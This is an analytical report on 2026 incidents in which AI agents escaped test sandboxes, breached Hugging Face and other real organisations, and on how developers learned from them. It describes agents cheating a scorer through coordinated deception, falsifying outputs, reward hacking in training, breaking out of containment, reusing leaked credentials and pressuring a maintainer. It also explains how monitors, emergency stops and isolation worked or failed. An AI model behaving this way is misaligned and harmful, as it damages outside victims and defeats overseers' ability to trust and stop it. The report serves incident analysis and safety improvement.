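OpenAI invited METR, the evaluator that also investigated Anthropic's incidents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reported on the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

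They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked for the whole test. They could then produce the correct answer to any task, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They divided up the work of deceiving this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

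OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so they gained nothing from the attack.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, although the accompanying post acknowledges that many carried on after they had the right answer. The difference affects which fix would help, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that already has one and is trying to learn how its answer will be scored.

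The investigators also found that agents had falsified outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small experiments, but they could not rule out falsification they had missed. A company that learns from transcripts needs to know that they are accurate.

Most of the transcripts were enormously long, so the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Others adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing and played down its deception. The investigators checked what they could by hand and concluded that they understood this incident less well than simpler ones. They also wrote that they could not have done the work in the time they had without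 AI.

The investigation reveals almost nothing about why nobody stopped the runs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, training methods, response and planned repairs, as well as the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. No outsider has published a check of OpenAI's account of who knew what on 27 June or 5 July. In interviews, however, several OpenAI researchers said that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, which makes it harder to argue that the behaviour was new to the company in July.

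METR had earlier said that a fuller inquiry should trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned measures would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower study could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the six days were a reasonable start.

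Critics still objected to the terms. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation terrifying. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral body to have the same access as America's transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

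### What OpenAI found in the training

OpenAI investigated the causes in training. It trained these models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If a model earns a high score through undetected cheating, training reinforces the cheating.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the breach: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' adoption of each other's goals. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time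 from there, and was rewarded for this as well.

OpenAI then looked for such behaviour across a training run that contributed to IM1. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents learned this by generalising from other training in which they had a tool for working together.

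The impossible tasks came from the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents had little reason to give up, because they got the same failing mark whether they admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found this when they examined the scoring, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in Fortune.

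These findings are consistent with each other, but they don't prove that the rewards caused the breach. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to IM1's behaviour. The company had also adjusted its monitor to catch behaviour it now knew about, so the rising curves were easier to see in August than in June. But Mowshowitz thinks the growing misbehaviour in training was "not that hidden". His criticism would apply most strongly to the team that saw the message board in May, since reviewing the training run then might have shown that OpenAI was rewarding the behaviour. The responders of 5 July had much less reason to review the training run because they were repairing a broken service.

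### The new escalation rules

OpenAI's revised procedure mostly covers what happens after somebody notices a problem. The company wants its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, and whoever receives the page may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

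Under the 30-minute rule, someone who wants to continue a run has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas on 27 June someone who wanted to stop the run would have had to argue for stopping. The rule also protects a person who pauses an expensive run and turns out to have had no reason to, because they followed the procedure. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment.

If the rule had existed in June, it would probably have changed the outcome of the alert, since the responders had already confirmed that the agents' activity was real. This assumes that the alert would have ranked as severe, which a network scan during a hacking test might not have. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to name the teams that must take part in a response, and to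 cover reports from employees as well as automatic alerts, which might have provided a way to escalate the observation in May. Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI described it in August.

The rule would not have affected the restart on 7 July, because the evaluations were already paused. OpenAI says it will make clear who approves the return to normal work, but a named person can still approve a restart without knowing what another team saw six weeks earlier. Since the breach, the company has also set conditions for restarting models, including monitoring, review and restrictions on network access. Those conditions would have made the July restart slower and safer even if the person approving it had known nothing about the message board.

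False alarms could weaken the rule. If severe alerts are usually wrong, the teams will either interrupt a lot of harmless work or habitually declare alerts false before the half hour is up. Outsiders couldn't tell which was happening unless OpenAI published how many alerts its staff receive and how many lead to a pause.

### Would the alarm have come a day earlier?

In August OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. It later tested this by replaying the agents' recorded activity with the new monitors, and published the result in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated computer each agent worked on) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business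 Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The dates in the technical report allow a rough check. The table counts back from 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers.

| Event | Time before the breach |
|---|---|
| Alert about network scanning, 27 June | About 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | More than 5 days |
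| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | About 77 hours |
| Agents break into another outside application, 9 July | About 44 hours |
| Alarm in OpenAI's replay | More than 30 hours |

OpenAI seems to be counting the escape from the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its own sandbox and then reached the internet. That is a reasonable definition, but agents had first regained internet access almost two days earlier. An alarm 30 minutes after that would have come about 76 hours before the breach, and OpenAI would presumably have quoted this bigger number if it were counting from then. If the alarm would instead have come close to 30 hours before the breach, agents would already have broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, so the new monitors might have protected Hugging Face but been too late for that customer.

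OpenAI ran the replay itself, knowing what the agents had done, and Diario TI says nobody has published an independent validation. METR and Redwood did later spend three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. The replay's speed may also be hard to guarantee. For its most advanced training runs, OpenAI has a model review an agent's work when the agent finishes a turn or condenses its notes to free up space. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is still moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

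Still, the claim that an alarm would have come more than a day early is plausible. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and the main gap in July was that nobody had switched on the monitors for these tests. On 19 July responders took five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first shutdowns. At that pace, with thirty hours' warning, they could have stopped the attack with a day to spare.

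But alerts had already reached OpenAI about 14 days before the breach and again more than five days before it. An earlier alarm would have helped only if people had responded to it differently, so OpenAI's claim depends more on the 30-minute rule than on the monitors. The claim also depends on whether a decision to stop the agents actually stops them, which OpenAI's automatic shut-off failed to do in September.

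## From a lesson to a working safeguard

By the end of August OpenAI had concluded that it must be able to stop its agents quickly. On 20 September an automatic stop failed, and a training run in which a model had got onto the internet continued for about two and a half more hours. Turning a lesson into a safeguard takes a lot of ordinary work. Somebody has to take charge of the fix, and engineers have to build it, test it and install it on every system with the same weakness. Somebody also has to check later that nobody has undone it. How long this takes depends a good deal on the kind of fix the company chooses.

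### Patch or redesign

A *patch* closes the route by which something went wrong, while a *redesign* changes the system to remove many routes at once. If agents reach the internet through a faulty service, engineers may be able to repair that service in a day or two. Rebuilding the training environment without an internet connection takes far longer, and researchers lose whatever they used the connection for.

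Patching is often the right way to start. A small change is easy to test and reverse, and it closes a known hole while people think about the rest of the problem. A company that goes straight to a redesign has to either leave the hole open until the redesign is finished or stop work. But a patch helps only until agents find another way through. After OpenAI patched its software service in July and resumed its evaluations, agents found one in less than two days.

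The choice depends heavily on how likely another route is. Call the cost of a patch *c*, the cost of an incident *h*, and the chance that agents find another route after any given patch *q*. The company should then expect *q* ÷ (1 − *q*) further incidents, and a policy of patching will cost it, on average,

*c* + (*h* + *c*) × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*).

A redesign that closes every route is worthwhile if it takes less time than the team can expect to lose to patches and further incidents. In an invented example, a patch takes a team one week and an incident takes ten. If *q* is 50%, the team can expect one further incident and a total of 12 weeks. If *q* is 90%, it can expect nine further incidents and a total of 100 weeks. A redesign that takes half a year would therefore be worthwhile at 90% but not at 50%.

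A company can get some idea of *q* by attacking its own system. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced the connections that models might use to reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It also had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service it had kept. That suggests a high *q*, and OpenAI was right not to rely on patches alone. It fixed those weaknesses and also cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

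OpenAI also drew a more general conclusion, writing in its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that the breach had shown why the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. This comes closer to double-loop learning, because OpenAI no longer assumes that containment will hold.

### What becomes of repairs in ordinary software

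Pope and Sillito (2026), computer scientists at Brigham Young University, followed repairs to ordinary software from plan to completion, using ten years of records from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. After a serious outage, Wikimedia's engineers publish a report and usually list changes that should prevent a repeat. Pope and Sillito compared 810 tasks from these reports with 492 randomly chosen tasks from the same period.

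The engineers gave post-incident tasks higher priority than ordinary tasks and completed a larger share of them (73% against 62%), but took longer to do so. The median completed post-incident task had been open for 68 days, compared with 29 days for ordinary tasks, and a quarter of the completed post-incident tasks had been open for 447 days or more. These times leave out 134 post-incident tasks that were still open when Pope and Sillito collected their data, so the real delays are probably longer.

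Pope and Sillito found no correlation between a task's priority and the time it stayed open. The exception was tasks marked "Unbreak Now!", which made up under 4% of the total. Engineers closed half of these within 12 hours.

The changes can't have taken long to write. More than half were to the files that configure Wikimedia's servers, where the median change was six lines. To find out what caused the delays, Pope and Sillito read 33 tasks, most of them slow for their priority. Some engineers had to investigate further before they knew what to change, or needed an expert who wasn't available. Others had competing work. Several tasks had got lost in the backlog, in some cases because it was unclear who owned them.

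Naming an owner takes the least effort of any step in the process, and it seems easy to skip. An engineer in another study said his organisation put the actions it agreed on after a failure into a wiki or an email, and that he didn't know whether anybody followed up.

Many lessons never become a task. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, an earlier and explicitly preliminary study, Sillito and Pope (2024) analysed 13 public incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven people who had worked on incidents. Only 29 of the 50 lessons in the reports came with a planned action. The companies may have recorded some actions elsewhere, or may have wanted a lesson only to inform later decisions.

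Sillito and Pope also describe how patches can take the place of a redesign. In 2018 a team at a large technology company was frustrated that configuration changes kept causing incidents, although engineers had fixed the specific fault each time. Over lunch the team designed a tool to handle such changes across the whole company, and one of them sent the design to management, but five years later nobody had started to build it.

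For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre and compared their answers with those from five pilot interviews in fields such as defence and healthcare. All ten engineers said that they kept meeting the same types of problem. None described a regular process for learning from failures, although the researchers had expected better habits where a software error can end a space mission. All ten engineers blamed a lack of time, though several admitted that repeating old mistakes also took time.

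One engineer explained that the team solved each problem for the scenario at hand instead of finding the general solution it needed. The most senior engineer remembered a project manager calling in tears because a satellite would not start. He recognised the failure as one the department had fixed three months earlier, but the fix had evidently not reached that project.

Ten interviewees, two of whom co-wrote the study, are too few to show how common these problems are, but their accounts illustrate what can go wrong after engineers have built a fix. Six of the ten said that knowledge disappeared when colleagues left, and a newcomer who doesn't know why a restriction exists may remove it because it gets in the way. One of Sillito and Pope's interviewees had seen changes made after one incident cause another incident.

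None of these studies measured whether the repairs worked. Pope and Sillito followed each change only until engineers added it to the shared code, and did not check whether it reached the running system. The 68 days therefore cover only part of the learning lag.

### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August grouped its planned repairs under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post OpenAI published eight days earlier, describes the state of the work more clearly.

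OpenAI had made the most progress on monitoring. Before the breach, it had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. By 18 August it required monitoring for all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had only "defined and started implementing" the stronger barriers around training, and many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. Monitoring probably advanced faster because engineers can add a monitor to an existing run, whereas better isolation means rebuilding the environment for each job.

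Twenty-five days after the technical report, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop that should have ended the run failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

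If the alert had top priority, OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied, and staff paused the run about two hours late. They were still faster than the responders of 19 July, who took five and a half hours. Business Today describes the response more favourably, writing that the early alert allowed the team to investigate during the run, but that is a benefit only if the team could have ended the run at any time.

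The table sets OpenAI's plans of August beside the events of 20 September and the arrangements it had reported by mid-November.

| Safeguard | Plan in August | 20 September | By mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes after monitoring picks up worrying activity | Within 15 minutes | Monitoring covers all frontier training runs and evaluations |
| Stopping a run | Staff pause it unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes | Automatic stop failed; about two and a half more hours of running | A central control stops further output within 35 seconds of an order |
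| Isolation | No single break-in should be enough to reach the internet | One configuration error gave limited access | No live internet in frontier training |
| Testing the barriers | More automated attacks by OpenAI on its own systems | Nobody had corrected the error before the model used it | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models attack the barriers continuously |

By September, OpenAI had the alarm from its plan working but had not finished the barriers or made sure that it could stop a run. The configuration error was also a harder case than the plan allowed for. OpenAI had designed its new barriers so that a break-in at one point would do little harm, but that doesn't help much if somebody has set up a barrier incorrectly. Wikimedia's engineers also spent much of their time correcting small configuration errors.

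The failed stop shows why emergency equipment has to be tested. A fault in an emergency stop can go unnoticed until someone needs to use the stop. An automatic stop adds a danger, because staff who believe it has worked may not use the manual one. The usual remedy is a drill, which for an AI developer would mean interrupting real training runs on ordinary days and accepting the lost time.

Nine days after the incident, OpenAI published training guidelines that recommend an alert system able to page a person and automatically pause the affected run (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The advice was sound, but OpenAI had just learned that such a system can be in place and still not work.

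OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which stops research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. Engineers put it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to remember to add a shut-off to each new experiment. People still have to decide to give the order, and the 35 seconds don't include the time that takes.

### The pause and the offline environment

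OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the September incident and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents found ways out that OpenAI had not known about, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and engineers made repairs before the restart.

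In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, the company said that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Such routes may be an acceptable risk if the monitors and the stop both work, but the three safeguards then depend on each other more than the word "offline" suggests.

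The new environment replaces the live internet with simulated websites and a large, searchable collection of stored web pages. Agents can still use browsers and write code inside it, so they can practise most of what customers will ask of them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The company intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would look like.

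People familiar with the work had doubted that anything like this was practical. In September an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained on X that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling the company to disconnect its models. He replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The last step of implementation never really ends for the same reason. With thousands of people making changes, any of them may reopen a connection by accident, so a test passed in October is weak evidence about the state of the system in December. It is reasonable for OpenAI to respond by continuously attacking its own barriers, provided that someone has time to fix the weaknesses this reveals.

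Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively require stationing research teams inside them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI's arrangement is presumably milder than what he described, since it isolates the models and the company has not announced plans to move researchers into data centres. OpenAI also did not act entirely alone, because Anthropic had begun to limit internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy on 23 October.

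The offline environment protects outsiders only during training. Once a model has passed a safety review, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and it has access to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls around it. A redesign can close many routes to the outside at one stage and still leave the next stage dependent on other safeguards.

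Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities they had found in its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. The patches may well work, but the learning lag for these vulnerabilities continues until someone checks them, and METR and Redwood are the obvious choice because they found the problems.

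For the larger lesson, going from first sighting to redesign took at least about four months. A team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May, and the company restarted training without live internet on 1 October. Treating the restart as the endpoint relies on OpenAI's own tests.

Even a correct fix can go unused. During its tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software. Brotli's developers had already fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem. But they did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw, so ordinary users went without the fix for months.

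### What the repairs cost

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped all research jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

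OpenAI's August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI stopped to fix its safety problems in the weeks after 20 September, though even then it stopped only work on its most capable models.

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched, though the share varies a lot between jobs. A company short of chips will notice the lost capacity every day, and may be tempted to cut back on monitoring once the memory of the incident fades.

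Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July and reassigned about 150 engineers. The number of engineers alone doesn't show how much this disrupted other work, which also depends on how long they were away and what they had to put off. Stopping evaluations also harms safety, because a developer that doesn't test its models knows less about what they can do. OpenAI tried to limit this kind of harm by moving its safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

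Since July, OpenAI has searched its models' past activity for other unauthorised behaviour and has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents. That search presumably needs some of the same security staff who are building the new barriers.

A pause helps repairs get done by stopping much of the work that competes with them. The software studies found that repairs at Wikimedia and at the space centre often lost out to other work, even when everyone agreed that they were important. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, on the time needed to meet the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Researchers who can't continue until the barriers are ready have a strong reason to help finish them.

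Teams waiting for safety work to be completed have a reason to declare it finished. The pressure to do so grows with each day of a pause, particularly if competitors are still training. This is one argument for an industry-wide slowdown. Someone outside the waiting teams should therefore decide when the work is good enough. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

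### David Robinson and OpenAI's safety culture

David Robinson thinks OpenAI's problems go deeper than any missing safeguard. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length on his blog thezvi, Robinson writes that as far as he knows he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants frontier developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow, careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

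The September incident partly supports Robinson. Someone made a configuration error, and both the barrier and the automatic stop failed. The monitoring worked, so OpenAI did have more than one layer of protection, but an engineer from a nuclear plant would probably have insisted on testing the stop before relying on it. OpenAI can hire people with this kind of expertise. If Robinson is right that it largely hasn't, some of the delay in building safeguards comes from its choices about whom to hire.

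Joshua Achiam, who had overlapped with Robinson at OpenAI, largely agreed with him in public. Writing in a personal capacity, he called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices good enough for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation needs to improve. Achiam is less critical of the company than Robinson is, because he treats the old practices as adequate for their time. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that the need for such expertise is not new and that even the culture Robinson asks for would be insufficient for much more capable systems.

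OpenAI's official response to the wider problem has mainly been to change its practices. Besides the new reviews, it has introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other dangerous industries already use them. In its September guidelines, the company called them an "aspirational north star". It warned that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

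That reply is partly right. Experience with reactors would help OpenAI to control changes, practise shutdowns and arrange independent checks, but it would help less with predicting how a new model will behave. Robinson accepts this limit. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a problem of science rather than engineering, and that the obstacle is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort.

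His distinction qualifies the claim that limited human capacity slows learning. More engineers, or more time for the same engineers, could have given OpenAI a reliable stop mechanism and better barriers before 20 September. But they could not have built a model that didn't look for a way out, because nobody yet knows how to do that dependably. OpenAI says it relies on sandboxes and security during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It therefore has to test the same barriers again with every stronger model.

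## Passing lessons between companies

OpenAI's repairs protected only OpenAI. For another company to benefit, OpenAI had to publish enough about what went wrong, someone at the other company had to see that its own systems could fail in a similar way, and someone there had to act. To use invented numbers, if each step independently has a 70% chance of happening, only about a third of lessons get through (0.7³ ≈ 34%).

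One lesson spread quickly in July 2026. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular about the three break-ins from its test environments. Irregular, which also tested OpenAI's models, told OpenAI on 29 July that some of them had reached the public internet from a test that should have been sealed, as OpenAI (2026) reported the following week. Within eight days, OpenAI's disclosure had led to news of another incident involving its models.

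### The tests built by Irregular

Several leading developers trust the start-up Irregular to test their models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how the company runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually with 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. One simulation tests whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and believed no real organisation used it, but they missed a little-known website that did. The instructions gave the model the addresses of simulated targets inside Irregular's network, and in most runs the model attacked those. In a handful of runs, it used an open internet connection to attack the real site.

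Models from at least four developers reached real organisations from Irregular's tests. All dates are in 2026.

| Developer and model | Models reached real systems | Developer knew | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April (earliest) | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini | May | By late July | 18 September |
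| OpenAI: models not named | Unknown | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | By late July | 5 or 6 August |

The entries for when Google and Meta knew are based on Irregular's statement that it told all affected developers in late July, reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Either company may have known sooner. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, and Fortune (2026) dates the first press report to 6 August.

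Gemini broke into three companies. It guessed a password at one, which had the same name as the test's fictional target. For the other two, it searched the web for the target's name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) reported that Meta's model exploited a vulnerability and made several changes inside an organisation's systems.

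Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real. Among Anthropic's models in the July report, only the unreleased research model stopped for that reason. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, the model usually carried on with the attack. Gemini's three stops could also be partly luck rather than a sign of better behaviour, and Google would need to repeat the runs to find out.

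None of the dated break-ins shows a company ignoring a lesson another had published. They all happened before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed what Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. Google could not have learned in May from an Anthropic incident that Anthropic had not noticed. The undated cases at OpenAI and Meta probably belong to the same period, since Irregular disabled the affected test soon after working through the problem with one customer, presumably Anthropic. But if someone had read the transcript of the Opus 4.6 run in January, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the internet connection before the break-ins of April and May.

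After OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began another outside test on 25 July. Agents had to break into three simulated networks, and AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

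Two of the 19 actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI reports that AISI's instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how agents could and could not use the open internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

By 25 July AISI could have known that a strong model in a hacking test might attack outsiders. But it had only had four days to apply the news, and someone there would have had to recognise that the same danger existed in a different set-up. OpenAI had described agents escaping from a sealed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately left the internet open. AISI did have working monitoring, and it noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI six days later. The Irregular incidents, by comparison,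 went unnoticed for months.

### Why lessons get stuck

Companies often keep quiet about incidents they do not regard as serious. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google made sure the three organisations Gemini had broken into knew about it. But Google told the public only after the Wall Street Journal had the story, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Google's explanation, in ETV Bharat, was that its safety checks had worked as intended. The silence probably did little harm to other developers' security, because Irregular had already warned its affected customers and Anthropic had published an account of the fault. But it deprived researchers of a case in which a model reportedly behaved well, which would have been useful to compare with the others.

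OpenAI made a similar choice in the spring. Its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The activity may have seemed minor at the time, but a short public note in the spring that agents were writing to outside websites might have given Anthropic a reason to search its records before July.

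A contractor has to consider its customers' secrets as well as its own. Irregular was the first to know that the fault affected several companies, yet it delayed its public account until the relevant customers had commented. It took the most urgent step, warning them privately, in the meantime, but an evaluator outside that group had to rely on the customers' separate announcements. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked whether further undisclosed incidents remained, Irregular said there were no "current open issues" and declined to clarify whether "issues" meant faults in its tests or incidents.

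#### Liability and security

Even a company that wants to share lessons may worry about lawsuits. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains that people who sue for damages have to establish a harm, so their lawyers would ask a court to make the company hand over any detailed internal record of harms. He points to a trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. This could make the company's own products safer, but other developers wouldn't see the incidents or the requirements.

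In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes the same conflict from the reader's side. The most useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A prosecutor would need the same facts. A company can reduce its legal exposure by leaving them out, but this makes the report less useful to engineers elsewhere.

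A full account of how an agent broke out may help attackers, particularly if other companies haven't yet fixed the same weakness. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of Claude uploading a malicious software package, but in July it held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations concerned. Irregular recommends that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which makes sense because there is little time to negotiate redactions during an incident.

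Engineers can pass on a fix without passing on the reason it matters. Brotli, a compression tool, had a flaw that OpenAI later reported, and the February 2026 fix was available to anyone who read the source code. But nobody yet knew that an attacker could use the flaw, so Brotli's developers had no pressing reason to release a new version, and companies that used the tool had no reason to treat the change as urgent. Secrecy and liability played no part in this case.

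Brotli was also an easy case once someone understood it, because its known maintainers can release a new version and users can check which version they run. But a developer that learns that "agents leave each other messages in shared software" has no update to install, so its staff have to work out what the finding means for their own systems.

#### Recognising a similar system

Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face breach is a good example of how a company can learn from another's incident. Anthropic looked for any test that should have been sealed but let Claude reach the internet. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown vulnerability in the service that supplied software packages, whereas Anthropic's models had used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic would have missed its own problem if it had only repaired the package service.

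The public account of a failure can also change after others have acted on it. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it had given up that view by September. A developer who read only the July post might have fixed its network settings and left its training alone. Anthropic's quick disclosure was still worthwhile because the network settings did need fixing, but the correction has to reach the same readers.

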